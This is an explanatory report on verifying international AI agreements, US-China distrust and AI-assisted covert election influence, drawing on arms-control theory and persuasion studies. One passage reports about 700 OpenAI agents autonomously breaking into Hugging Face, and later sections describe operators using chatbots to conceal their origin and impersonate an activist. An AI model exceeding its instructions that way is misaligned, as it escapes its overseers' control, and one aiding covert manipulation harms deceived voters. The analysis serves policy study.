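# Trust and verification in international AI agreements, and the problem of covert misuse

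## What does it mean to verify a promise about AI?

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. States have verified agreements on missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons for decades. In artificial intelligence (AI), verification would let one government check another's promise to limit the AI systems it builds or what it uses them for. The state that checks is the verifier, and the state it checks is the inspected party, which technical papers call the prover.

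As of early December 2026, no publicly known AI agreement between rival powers includes a verification regime. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should keep control of major military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. American AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but that agreement is with their own government and no rival state is a party to it.

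### From monitoring to enforcement

In ordinary speech, "verification" covers several activities that different people carry out at different times. Monitoring is the collection of data, such as satellite photographs of a building site, an inspector's count of chips or a meter's record of electricity use. Verification is the comparison of that data with the text of the promise to judge how well they match. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from a UN research institute and a London verification centre, treats monitoring as a means of judging compliance. A government must then decide whether to call its analysts' findings a breach. Enforcement may follow, through sanctions, a halt to chip sales or withdrawal from the agreement.

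Suppose two states have agreed to cap the size of AI projects. A power meter at a data centre records three months of heavy use (monitoring). Analysts compare the readings with the declared work and conclude that the site probably exceeded the cap (verification). The foreign minister then has to decide whether to accuse the other state publicly, which may end the agreement, or raise the matter quietly. Either way, somebody still has to make the other state stop.

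The United States assesses monitoring and verification separately. When a president submits an arms treaty to the Senate, the State Department writes a formal assessment of verification, and the intelligence community usually supplies a separate one on monitoring (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). In *Witness for the Prosecution*, the arms control specialist Edward Ifft defines the terms slightly differently, treating the political judgement as part of verification. He also notes that inspection teams may report an "ambiguity" but never a "violation". This rule makes their visits less confrontational and reflects the fact that a finding of breach may need information from sources the inspectors never see.

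The later steps have often been the slow ones. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), from the American think tank NIPP, dates the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, a very large structure that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, from 1983 to 1993. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea's non-compliance with nuclear safeguards to the UN Security Council, and Ifft, writing about two years later, found that the Council had taken no action. Podvig and Woolf conclude in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control* (2019) that success in resolving complaints under three treaties between Washington and Moscow often depended more on politics than on technique. Better instruments for AI would therefore help much more with the first two steps than with the others.

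### Models, chips and compute

A modern AI model is a file of numbers, often many billions of them, called weights or parameters, together with the code that runs it. During training, a computer passes huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model, altering its behaviour with a much smaller amount of further training. A workload is any one job on the chips, such as a training step or a reply to a prompt.

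All of this uses compute, or processing power, which engineers count in chips or in the arithmetic operations that chips perform (FLOP, for floating-point operations). *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led technical and political survey by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reported that the largest models of the time took tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to build.

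Most proposals for checking AI agreements start with chips, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why. Advanced developers need chips, which outsiders can count and suppliers can withhold. The chips sit in large buildings that draw a great deal of power, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of a model, have none of these properties and are easy to copy.

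Weights are also easy to copy. A company that keeps its weights private can log users' requests and refuse some of them. If it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable chips can run the resulting open-weight model unobserved. Chinese companies have typically published their weights, and American firms use these models widely, but Beijing is now moving to keep the most capable ones closed (MacCarthy 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). Harack and colleagues estimate that someone can slightly modify an open model and run it on a small scale for thousands of dollars on ordinary consumer hardware. A satellite might detect signs that such a model is being created, but running it may leave almost no trace.

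### Promises about holding, building and using

An aim such as "prevent dangerous AI" is too vague for an inspector to check. Governments have to turn it into specific claims that can be checked, a task that *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats as a subject in its own right. The evidence needed differs greatly depending on whether a claim is about what a state holds, what it builds or what it uses AI for.

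A promise about holdings might read:

> Each party shall declare the number, type and location of all AI chips under its control, and shall admit inspectors to count them.

A promise about holding chips can be checked against factory output, customs records and serial numbers, and by walking through the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspectors could start at once if states let them in, counting the chips and leaving cameras to show that none are removed. A promise about holding models is much harder to verify. If a state promised not to keep a copy of a particular set of weights, it would have to show that no copy existed on any disk, and Harack and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to prove that data has not been copied.

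A promise about building concerns training:

> Neither party shall begin a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations unless it has declared the run in advance and opened it to monitoring.

The threshold here is only an illustration. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* works through a clause much like this one between the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter agreement, under which a coalition led by the same two countries would restrict the scale of training outright. The relevant evidence includes the chip inventory, power consumption, traffic between chips and logs of what the chips did. This evidence is imperfect because a developer can split one run among several sites so that no single site looks suspicious. Algorithms also improve, so a run that stays under the threshold may one day produce the capability the threshold was meant to prevent.

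A promise about use might read:

> Neither party shall use AI to influence the outcome of an election in the other's territory.

Counting chips hardly helps here, because both states own their chips lawfully and the agreement permits the model. The evidence relevant to the clause would be the content of requests and replies, the identity of whoever gave the order, and traces on the receiving end, such as a network of false accounts. Insiders may be more useful than instruments, because a witness can explain the purpose of an activity, which a power meter cannot measure. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective for a wide range of claims.

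Promises to keep AI away from financial sabotage or biological weapons work resemble this election clause, because each forbids an act that has a similar lawful use, run on the same chips and perhaps the same model. A system that writes campaign material in one language can write it in another, for another country's voters. Trading software that manages a bank's risk could also place orders meant to start a panic, and a model that helps to design a vaccine handles much of the biology that a weapons programme would need. This problem predates AI. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and Ifft observes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the "capability" to make biological weapons, so having that capability is not evidence of a breach.

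The lawful act and the forbidden one differ in purpose, and Harack and colleagues exclude claims about intent from their analysis because nobody can verify them, even in principle. A verifier can check observable conduct, so drafters might replace "influence an election" with something narrower, such as a ban on state agencies operating accounts that pose as the other country's citizens. They might also restrict how models are built instead of how they are used, for example by forbidding training on specified data about dangerous pathogens. Both changes give the verifier something to look for, but they also narrow the promise. The first leaves out every method it does not name, and the second does not restrict what a permitted general-purpose model can already do.

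Some researchers are more hopeful about verifying how AI is used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says a verification system could check, among other things, whether an AI system was used in a particular industry, such as health care, finance or the military. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computations in data centres, including those that produce replies to users, are unverifiable today but could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. But knowing that a model is being used in finance doesn't establish whether someone is using it to cause a crash. Scher and Thiergart add that monitoring inference requires knowing about every running copy of a model, which is hard for a closed model and harder once anyone can download the weights.

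### Showing that something is not happening

Nearly every promise of restraint is a negative claim, of the form "we are not doing this anywhere". According to Harack and colleagues, a state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but no single demonstration can prove that it lacks one, so it must assemble many kinds of evidence. For example, it can open a laboratory and account for the work of the team inside, but it can hardly show that no second team exists elsewhere.

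Ifft writes that international inspectors may learn enough to say that a state is breaking the rules, but that it may be unwise for them to certify that a state is following them, because they may have visited the wrong site, come at the wrong time or missed the right people. He adds that this principle, taken to extremes, would mean that no dispute could ever be resolved. UNIDIR and VERTIC mention a related risk, that a cheating state might welcome inspectors in the hope of being declared compliant.

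A clean inspection is stronger evidence of compliance if the inspection was likely to catch cheating. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other side is cheating, and an inspection would detect cheating half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the verifier's estimate falls to about 11 per cent, and a second, independent inspection with the same result lowers it to about 6. If the inspection would detect cheating one time in twenty, a clean result lowers the estimate only from 20 per cent to 19.

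Compute offers a partial solution because it is limited. The more of its computing time a state can account for, the less remains for anything hidden. A state with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, has 876 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 69 million of them. If the state can account for a little over 92 per cent of the hours, too few remain for a forbidden run that year. How a data centre could prove what its chips did is a separate technical question, but accounting for that share of the hours may be achievable.

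The same calculation gives a very different result for a promise about use. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per weight for each token (a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word). By that rule, a model with 70 billion weights could write a million texts of 750 words each in roughly 100 chip-hours, or four days on one chip. Real systems are less efficient, perhaps several times less. Even so, to rule out such a campaign by accounting alone, the state would have to explain all but about one chip-hour in every nine million.

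The sum also assumes that the verifier knows how many chips there are. Harack and colleagues concede that a secret factory or a smuggled shipment would make it wrong. They add that the money and skilled people a country commits to known production are no longer available for hidden production. The accounting puts a limit on hidden activity but cannot reduce it to zero.

Governments have never had certainty in arms control, but they have signed treaties anyway. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz told senators that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" (quoted by Harack and colleagues), but he defended the missile treaty they were considering as verifiable enough. American law also treats verification as a matter of degree. Under the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance*, the Secretary of State reports the degree to which the United States can verify an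 agreement. Scher and Thiergart likewise define verification mechanisms as tools that give one party "greater confidence" in the other.

The confidence states need depends on how much harm a hidden breach would do and whether they would learn of it early enough to respond. States spent decades working on verification before agreeing to the Chemical Weapons Convention. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, which Harack and colleagues attribute partly to the great powers' doubt that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The researchers expect states to demand much stronger verification for an AI agreement if they come to see AI as decisive for their security.

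That judgement is for politicians to make, and they may disagree. According to War on the Rocks, in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on a figure from seismologists, who could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty agreed later that year banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground, where inspectors would have been needed. An AI agreement could similarly cover large training runs but leave out covert use.

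## Why do states distrust one another's AI programmes?

Two states may race to build dangerous weapons even if both would rather not. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated this with Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag only if each of them stays at his post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats the rabbit and the others go hungry. They all prefer venison, so none wants to cheat the others. But a hunter who suspects that his neighbour is about to leave does better to leave first. The neighbour might leave because he misunderstood the plan, can't resist a passing rabbit, or fears that another hunter will leave. Voicing the suspicion makes things worse, because it gives the others a reason to suspect the hunter who spoke.

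States also distrust one another because a leader who sincerely accepts a limit cannot bind her successors to it. In addition, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, which political scientists call the security dilemma. The navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping before the First World War could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies, and Jervis notes that the British often overlooked this. AI creates a similar problem, because a model that can find flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in a rival's software.

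Officials may not even consider mutual restraint. In a British army memorandum of 1903 that Jervis quotes, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He favoured building it after considering what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but he did not mention the possibility that neither would.

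### How much trust does restraint require?

A little algebra makes the hunters' problem more precise. Suppose a state must choose between restraint and racing without knowing what its rival will do. Four outcomes are possible, and the state attaches a value to each:

- R, if both states restrain themselves
- T, if it exploits a rival that is restraining itself
- P, if both race
- S, if it restrains itself while the rival cheats

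Let p be the probability that the rival keeps its word. Restraint is then worth pR + (1−p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1−p)P. If R is greater than T, restraint is at least as good as racing when

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. Restraint is worth the risk only if the probability that the other side is acting in good faith is at least this high. P − S is what the state loses by trusting a rival that cheats, and R − T is what it loses by cheating a rival that has kept its word. The values below are illustrative.

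| Situation | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Early warning of cheating | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| An open race is more dangerous for both | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Being cheated is disastrous | 4 | 3 | 2 | −18 | about 95% |
| Exploiting the rival is better than mutual restraint | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | none is enough |

Early warning halves the threshold, even though the rival is no more honest, because the state finds out in time to restart its own programme and so loses less if it is cheated. In the last row, T exceeds R, and the state does better by racing whatever the rival does. Trust alone can't help in that case. An agreement would have to make cheating less rewarding, for example by penalising it or exposing it before the cheater benefits.

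Jervis thought the harm a state would suffer from being exploited was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign. He gives the example of the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how bad exploitation would be (S in the table). Opponents believed the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

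The same disagreement matters a great deal for AI. If a secret lead of a few months brings only a temporary advantage, a state can tolerate being cheated. If the leader can turn a short lead into permanent dominance, the payoff from being cheated (S) falls for the state that expects to be behind, and the payoff from cheating (T) rises for the state that expects to be ahead. War on the Rocks argues that a state expecting a decisive advantage has little reason to join an agreement to give warning of large training runs, because warning would weaken that advantage. Nobody knows whether a short lead could bring permanent dominance, but a government that believes it could will demand much more trust than one that doesn't.

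### Why promises are not enough

If both states preferred mutual restraint, they could presumably say so. The political scientist James Fearon thinks it "farfetched" that two states would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only problem. His *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identifies two harder problems.

The first reason is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. A state that plans to cheat has as much reason to promise restraint as an honest one, so its rival learns nothing from the promise. Revealing the truth can also harm the state that reveals it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, whereas the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of how well its army could fight. The Russians might have compromised if Japan had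 explained this, but they had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining the war plan could have ruined it.

The second problem is commitment, which can arise even if each side understands the other perfectly. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often discourage cheating by refusing to cooperate next time, but this doesn't work when the first betrayal kills the victim. A decisive lead in AI, if one is possible, would create a similar problem.

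A state may also distrust a rival's promises because the rival is growing stronger. Suppose that everything in dispute between states A and B is worth 1 a year, that each year counts for 10 per cent less than the year before, and that a war would do B damage worth 1. All the years together are then worth 10. If A has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, fighting now is worth 4 to B. Now suppose that A's chance will rise to 70 per cent next year and stay there. In Fearon's model, A will then demand 80 per cent of what is in dispute. Even if A gives B everything this year, peace is worth only 2.8 to B, so B fights. If A's chance were to rise only to 55 per cent, peace would be worth 4.15, and B would accept it. B fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and A can't credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger.

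*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's problems to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war, and that commitment is the more serious problem. But the worked example assumes that both sides know how far the balance of power will shift, and in AI neither side knows this. Fearon thinks that fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, but he doubts that it caused the war on its own. He also thinks a rising state can sometimes reassure others by giving away some of the sources of its strength. For AI, that might mean sharing chips or access to models, which is roughly the opposite of what export controls do.

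Actions that a cheat would be unwilling to take can be more convincing than promises. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. He treats trust as the probability that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version in which the players cooperate or compete first over something small and then over something larger.

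The first step has to be the right size to build trust. With the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use, an honest player will risk the larger round straight away only if it sees at least a 50 per cent chance that the other player is honest. If each player puts that chance at only 20 per cent, the first step has to be worth between 40 and about 67 per cent of the second. A hostile player will cooperate in a smaller step to win trust and cheat later, and an honest player will be too afraid to try a larger one. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, the range narrows to between 20 and 25 per cent. Some workable first step always exists in theory, but it becomes harder to find as trust falls. In an AI agreement, exchanging a telephone number would probably be too small a step to prove anything, while opening every data centre at once would be too risky.

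Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. As predicted, honest players were best at identifying each other when the first round had intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation significantly harder, although in theory players should have overcome it. Governments have intelligence services and advisers that laboratory players lack, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a single well-chosen gesture would establish trust between Washington and Beijing.

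### Can outsiders tell civilian AI from military AI?

The security dilemma would largely disappear if states could distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis argues that peaceful states could then recognise each other and would have warning of aggression, because an attacker would first have to build offensive weapons, which usually takes time. He admits that the distinction is often unclear. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, for example, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

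Almost all technology has both military and civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that whether this prevents arms control depends on how it affects the information states can get and are willing to give. It defines distinguishability as how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration as how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy. If the uses are hard to distinguish, a verifier has to look more closely, and if the technology is also highly integrated, looking closely exposes a great deal that has nothing to do with weapons.

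Missiles in fixed silos are relatively easy to observe and to distinguish from civilian technology, whereas military uses of biotechnology are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology is part of ordinary industry. War on the Rocks places the computing clusters that train advanced AI somewhere between the two. A large cluster is easy to find, but it is much harder to determine who uses it, because it may serve a commercial product, an intelligence agency and a military programme at once.

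Finished models are closer to the biotechnology end and have spread quickly through the economy, even between the rivals. MacCarthy reports that Airbnb uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service, and cites an analyst's figure that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

Breaking a promise about training takes time, which gives the rival some chance of noticing. If a state breaks a promise about use, the rival may get no warning, so S stays low and the trust threshold stays high.

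### What Washington and Beijing accuse each other of

On 8 September 2026, three American government agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The firms allegedly used distillation, in which a developer trains one model partly on the outputs of another. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

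Accusing Beijing of knowing about the distillation is a weaker charge than accusing it of directing it, and no agreement between the two governments forbade distillation. But an American official who believes the accusation will expect less good faith from Beijing elsewhere, so it still affects p. The dispute also illustrates the problem of distinguishability, because a company that distils a model sends it requests and collects the replies, just as an ordinary customer does.

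Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, claim that China wants international controls on AI because it intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey. They cite China's record on trade agreements and compare it to Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. These examples are evidence of how states sometimes behave, but they don't show what Beijing intends to do about AI. Their other argument, which doesn't depend on cheating, is that China gains if everybody else slows down, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips.

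Many in Beijing suspect that American AI safety proposals are a way to hold China back. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow its most advanced work. He also wanted the United States to keep blocking chip sales to China, restrict distillation and prevent the theft of model weights. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that when a safety proposal also aims to preserve an American lead, Beijing is likely to judge it both as a safety measure and as an attempt to keep that lead. China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's remarks a "Cold War playbook", and Beijing has accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", as reported in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

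American chips have also aroused suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the chip designer Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, but the concern was plausible because American lawmakers had already proposed location checks for exported chips. A similar function might one day help to verify an agreement, but a state that already fears hidden controls in its chips will be reluctant to accept it.

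The American and Chinese governments have begun to restrict the use of AI models partly because they distrust each other. Washington has used export controls to decide which American models companies may release and to whom, partly because it suspected that people in China could use them to attack American infrastructure. MacCarthy describes this power as in effect a "kill switch" and warns that it will make other countries less willing to rely on American AI. Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, claiming that security flaws allow American surveillance. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned in an article reported by the Associated Press that others could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to turn software flaws into weapons against Chinese infrastructure. Each restriction may be sensible on its own, but it also gives the other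 government a new reason to take precautions.

### Accident or attack?

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, acting autonomously, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision. Both companies are American and no foreign government was involved, but the incident changes how a government might interpret a similar break-in from abroad.

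Suppose Chinese investigators find an American company's AI agents inside a hospital network. A few years ago they could reasonably have assumed that someone had ordered the intrusion. Now they must also consider that the agents may have exceeded their instructions and that the company may not yet know. The traces in the network may be the same in either case. If the investigators mistake an accident for an attack, their government may retaliate against a state that did not order one. But a state that does order an attack can more easily pass it off as an accident if governments become used to accepting that explanation.

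An explanation from the other side would be worth little by itself, since a guilty government would blame a runaway agent just as an innocent one would. Fearon's point about promises also applies to such denials. The American government could make its account more believable by handing over the company's records or ordering the company to stop the agents, but it would have to act quickly. Past crises suggest this could be difficult. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington said was an accident.

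A government that intends to keep an AI agreement might also break it by accident because it cannot control its companies' systems, just as one of Rousseau's hunters might leave his post because he cannot control himself. The p in the trust threshold should therefore reflect the other side's competence as well as its honesty.

### "We can't verify"

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, has rejected the idea of an agreement to slow development. He said in September that China had already turned it down, and that the United States could not check China's AI commitments the way it could check Soviet nuclear commitments. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press.

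This is roughly right about many promises on use, but too sweeping for promises about chips and large training runs. For those, the bigger obstacle may be that neither government has yet agreed to let the other's inspectors in. Sacks's argument also assumes that only the United States would show restraint, which is the S outcome. If an uncontrolled race is dangerous for both countries, P is lower than he seems to assume, which may lower the threshold. The threshold falls less, or not at all, if a rival's secret programme could cause an accident that also harms the restrained state.

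Several people on both sides think cooperation is possible. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for it. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could help just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Amodei wants to keep China behind, but said slowing AI globally would require its cooperation. A social media account linked to Chinese state media set the condition that the United States first show that safety rules bind its own companies. In Kydd's terms, this is a request for a costly signal, because a government determined to win a race would be reluctant to hold back its own firms.

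Analysts disagree about whether trust has to come first. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that talks would produce substance only after the two sides had built mutual trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that a system for notifying each other of AI incidents would not require strategic trust, because it rests on vulnerabilities that both countries share. Sun's view fits a small measure like this better, because the trust threshold is low. A state loses little if its rival fails to send a warning, so it can take part even if it thinks the rival is probably dishonest. But for the same reason, taking part would reveal little about whether either state could be trusted with a larger promise.

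## How could a state secretly use AI to sway another country's election?

An influence operation is an attempt to change what people believe or how they act while hiding who is behind it. A foreign ministry runs one if it pays people to pose as local voters and criticise a candidate, but not if the minister makes the same criticism in a speech, because voters then know where it comes from.

The operators of such a campaign have to produce the material, choose an audience, reach that audience and hide the sponsor. A Russian operation in October 2026 against a Democratic candidate for the US Senate involved all four, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The operators, whom researchers call Storm-1516, released two fraudulent videos that were probably made with AI. They tend to choose stories that already circulate among Americans.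 A month-old X account with few followers posted the videos. The account's stated location was the United States, although X had warned that it might be disguising its location. Fifteen automated accounts shared the post immediately, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings spread one of the videos. One video had about 857,000 views within a day.

### Which parts does AI make cheaper?

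AI has cut the cost of producing content more than any other cost of an influence campaign. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one man in Bangladesh used Claude, its AI model, to write at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting a party that had lost power. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, sometimes rewriting one story in opposite political directions for different readers. Writing all this text takes almost no compute. Iranian propaganda institutions also had Claude write manuals and campaign plans, which Anthropic thinks would otherwise have required a fully staffed office.

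AI also makes it easier to target voters. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a system that combined census data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. But it is unclear how much an operator gains by tailoring messages to individuals. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found messages matched to a reader's psychology were significantly more persuasive, but also a much larger trial that found only a small benefit.

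AI helps much less with distribution, because it can create accounts and posts but not an audience. The French agency's sites had more than 250 fake commenters on X and still attracted little visible engagement. Among the nine operations Anthropic described, the widest genuine reach came through state media that already had listeners. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator supplied Claude-written material to Radio Lengo Songo, which investigators say the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner created in 2017.

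AI can both help and hinder concealment. It can write like a native speaker, which removes a common clue that a writer is foreign. Operators in Russia told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). They were promoting a supposed think tank in Israel. Its website included an article, not written by ChatGPT, that called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. By using ChatGPT, the operators also exposed their drafts to OpenAI, an American company that looks for such campaigns.

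### How persuasive is a chatbot?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest trial. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position on a 100-point scale before and after. Compared with people who had no conversation, they moved 8.3 points towards the model's position when researchers told the model only to be persuasive, and 10.6 points when they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points.

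Extra training raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model, so a state would not need the best model available. Conversation with AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI. These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, at least when they were paid to read it for a survey.

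In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran four randomised experiments on the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants talked for three to five rounds with a model that argued for one side. They found larger changes in candidate preference than researchers usually see from video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

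*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a human. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation each. The debaters moved participants by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, AI raised charity donations from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

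The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers forced it to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart, so an operator could lie without losing much persuasive power.

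When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### From a survey to an electorate

These figures come from people who had signed up for surveys, so they don't measure the effect of a covert campaign. In the 2026 study, participants typically spent 14 minutes in conversation. Those in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A covert operator has to get past the platforms' defences, find voters who are doing something else and hold their attention.

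If one voter in 200 has a long conversation with a covert chatbot and changes their opinion by 13 points on a 100-point scale, the average shift across the whole electorate is 0.065 points. If only 1.9 of the 13 points remain by polling day, the average shift is less than 0.01. Many of the people whose opinions changed would also still vote as they had intended, because a change of opinion on one policy need not change a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that how many people see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is.

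The experiments could understate the danger. A campaign could talk to the same person repeatedly, or concentrate on a district where a few hundred votes decide the result. It could also exploit an existing relationship. Anthropic found that people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the MEK, had instructed Claude to imitate a real activist after reading about 8,400 of his Telegram posts. They then used it for live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. This was not a state operation, but a state could do the same without having to persuade strangers to start talking.

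Some operations have a main goal other than changing votes. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign propaganda, told KPBS that Russia's main concern is to weaken American support for Ukraine. An operation with that goal could succeed even if Russia's preferred candidates lose.

### What have states done?

The clearest election case in Anthropic's investigation concerns Moldova. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce articles from local news and polling data, and spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the work reached Russian state media. It matched one text to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but could not determine how much of the outlets' output involved Claude.

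OpenAI has found people in China using ChatGPT for covert influence operations. One user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked it to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that it had banned two more groups of accounts, probably from China.

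Vanderbilt University (2025) published nearly 400 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company founded by a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson describe a business that collects data, builds detailed profiles and uses AI to spread propaganda. GoLaxy profiled more than 2,000 American political figures and opinion leaders, according to GovConExec's *China Using AI Firms for Sophisticated Propaganda Campaigns*. The researchers also said GoLaxy had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, but Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control.

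GoLaxy denied building a bot network or working on any election. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a disgruntled employee leaked the documents, and most of those with dates are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so some are older than ChatGPT. Internal documents are good evidence of what a company wanted to build and sell but weaker evidence of what it ran, and they can't show whether any voter changed her mind.

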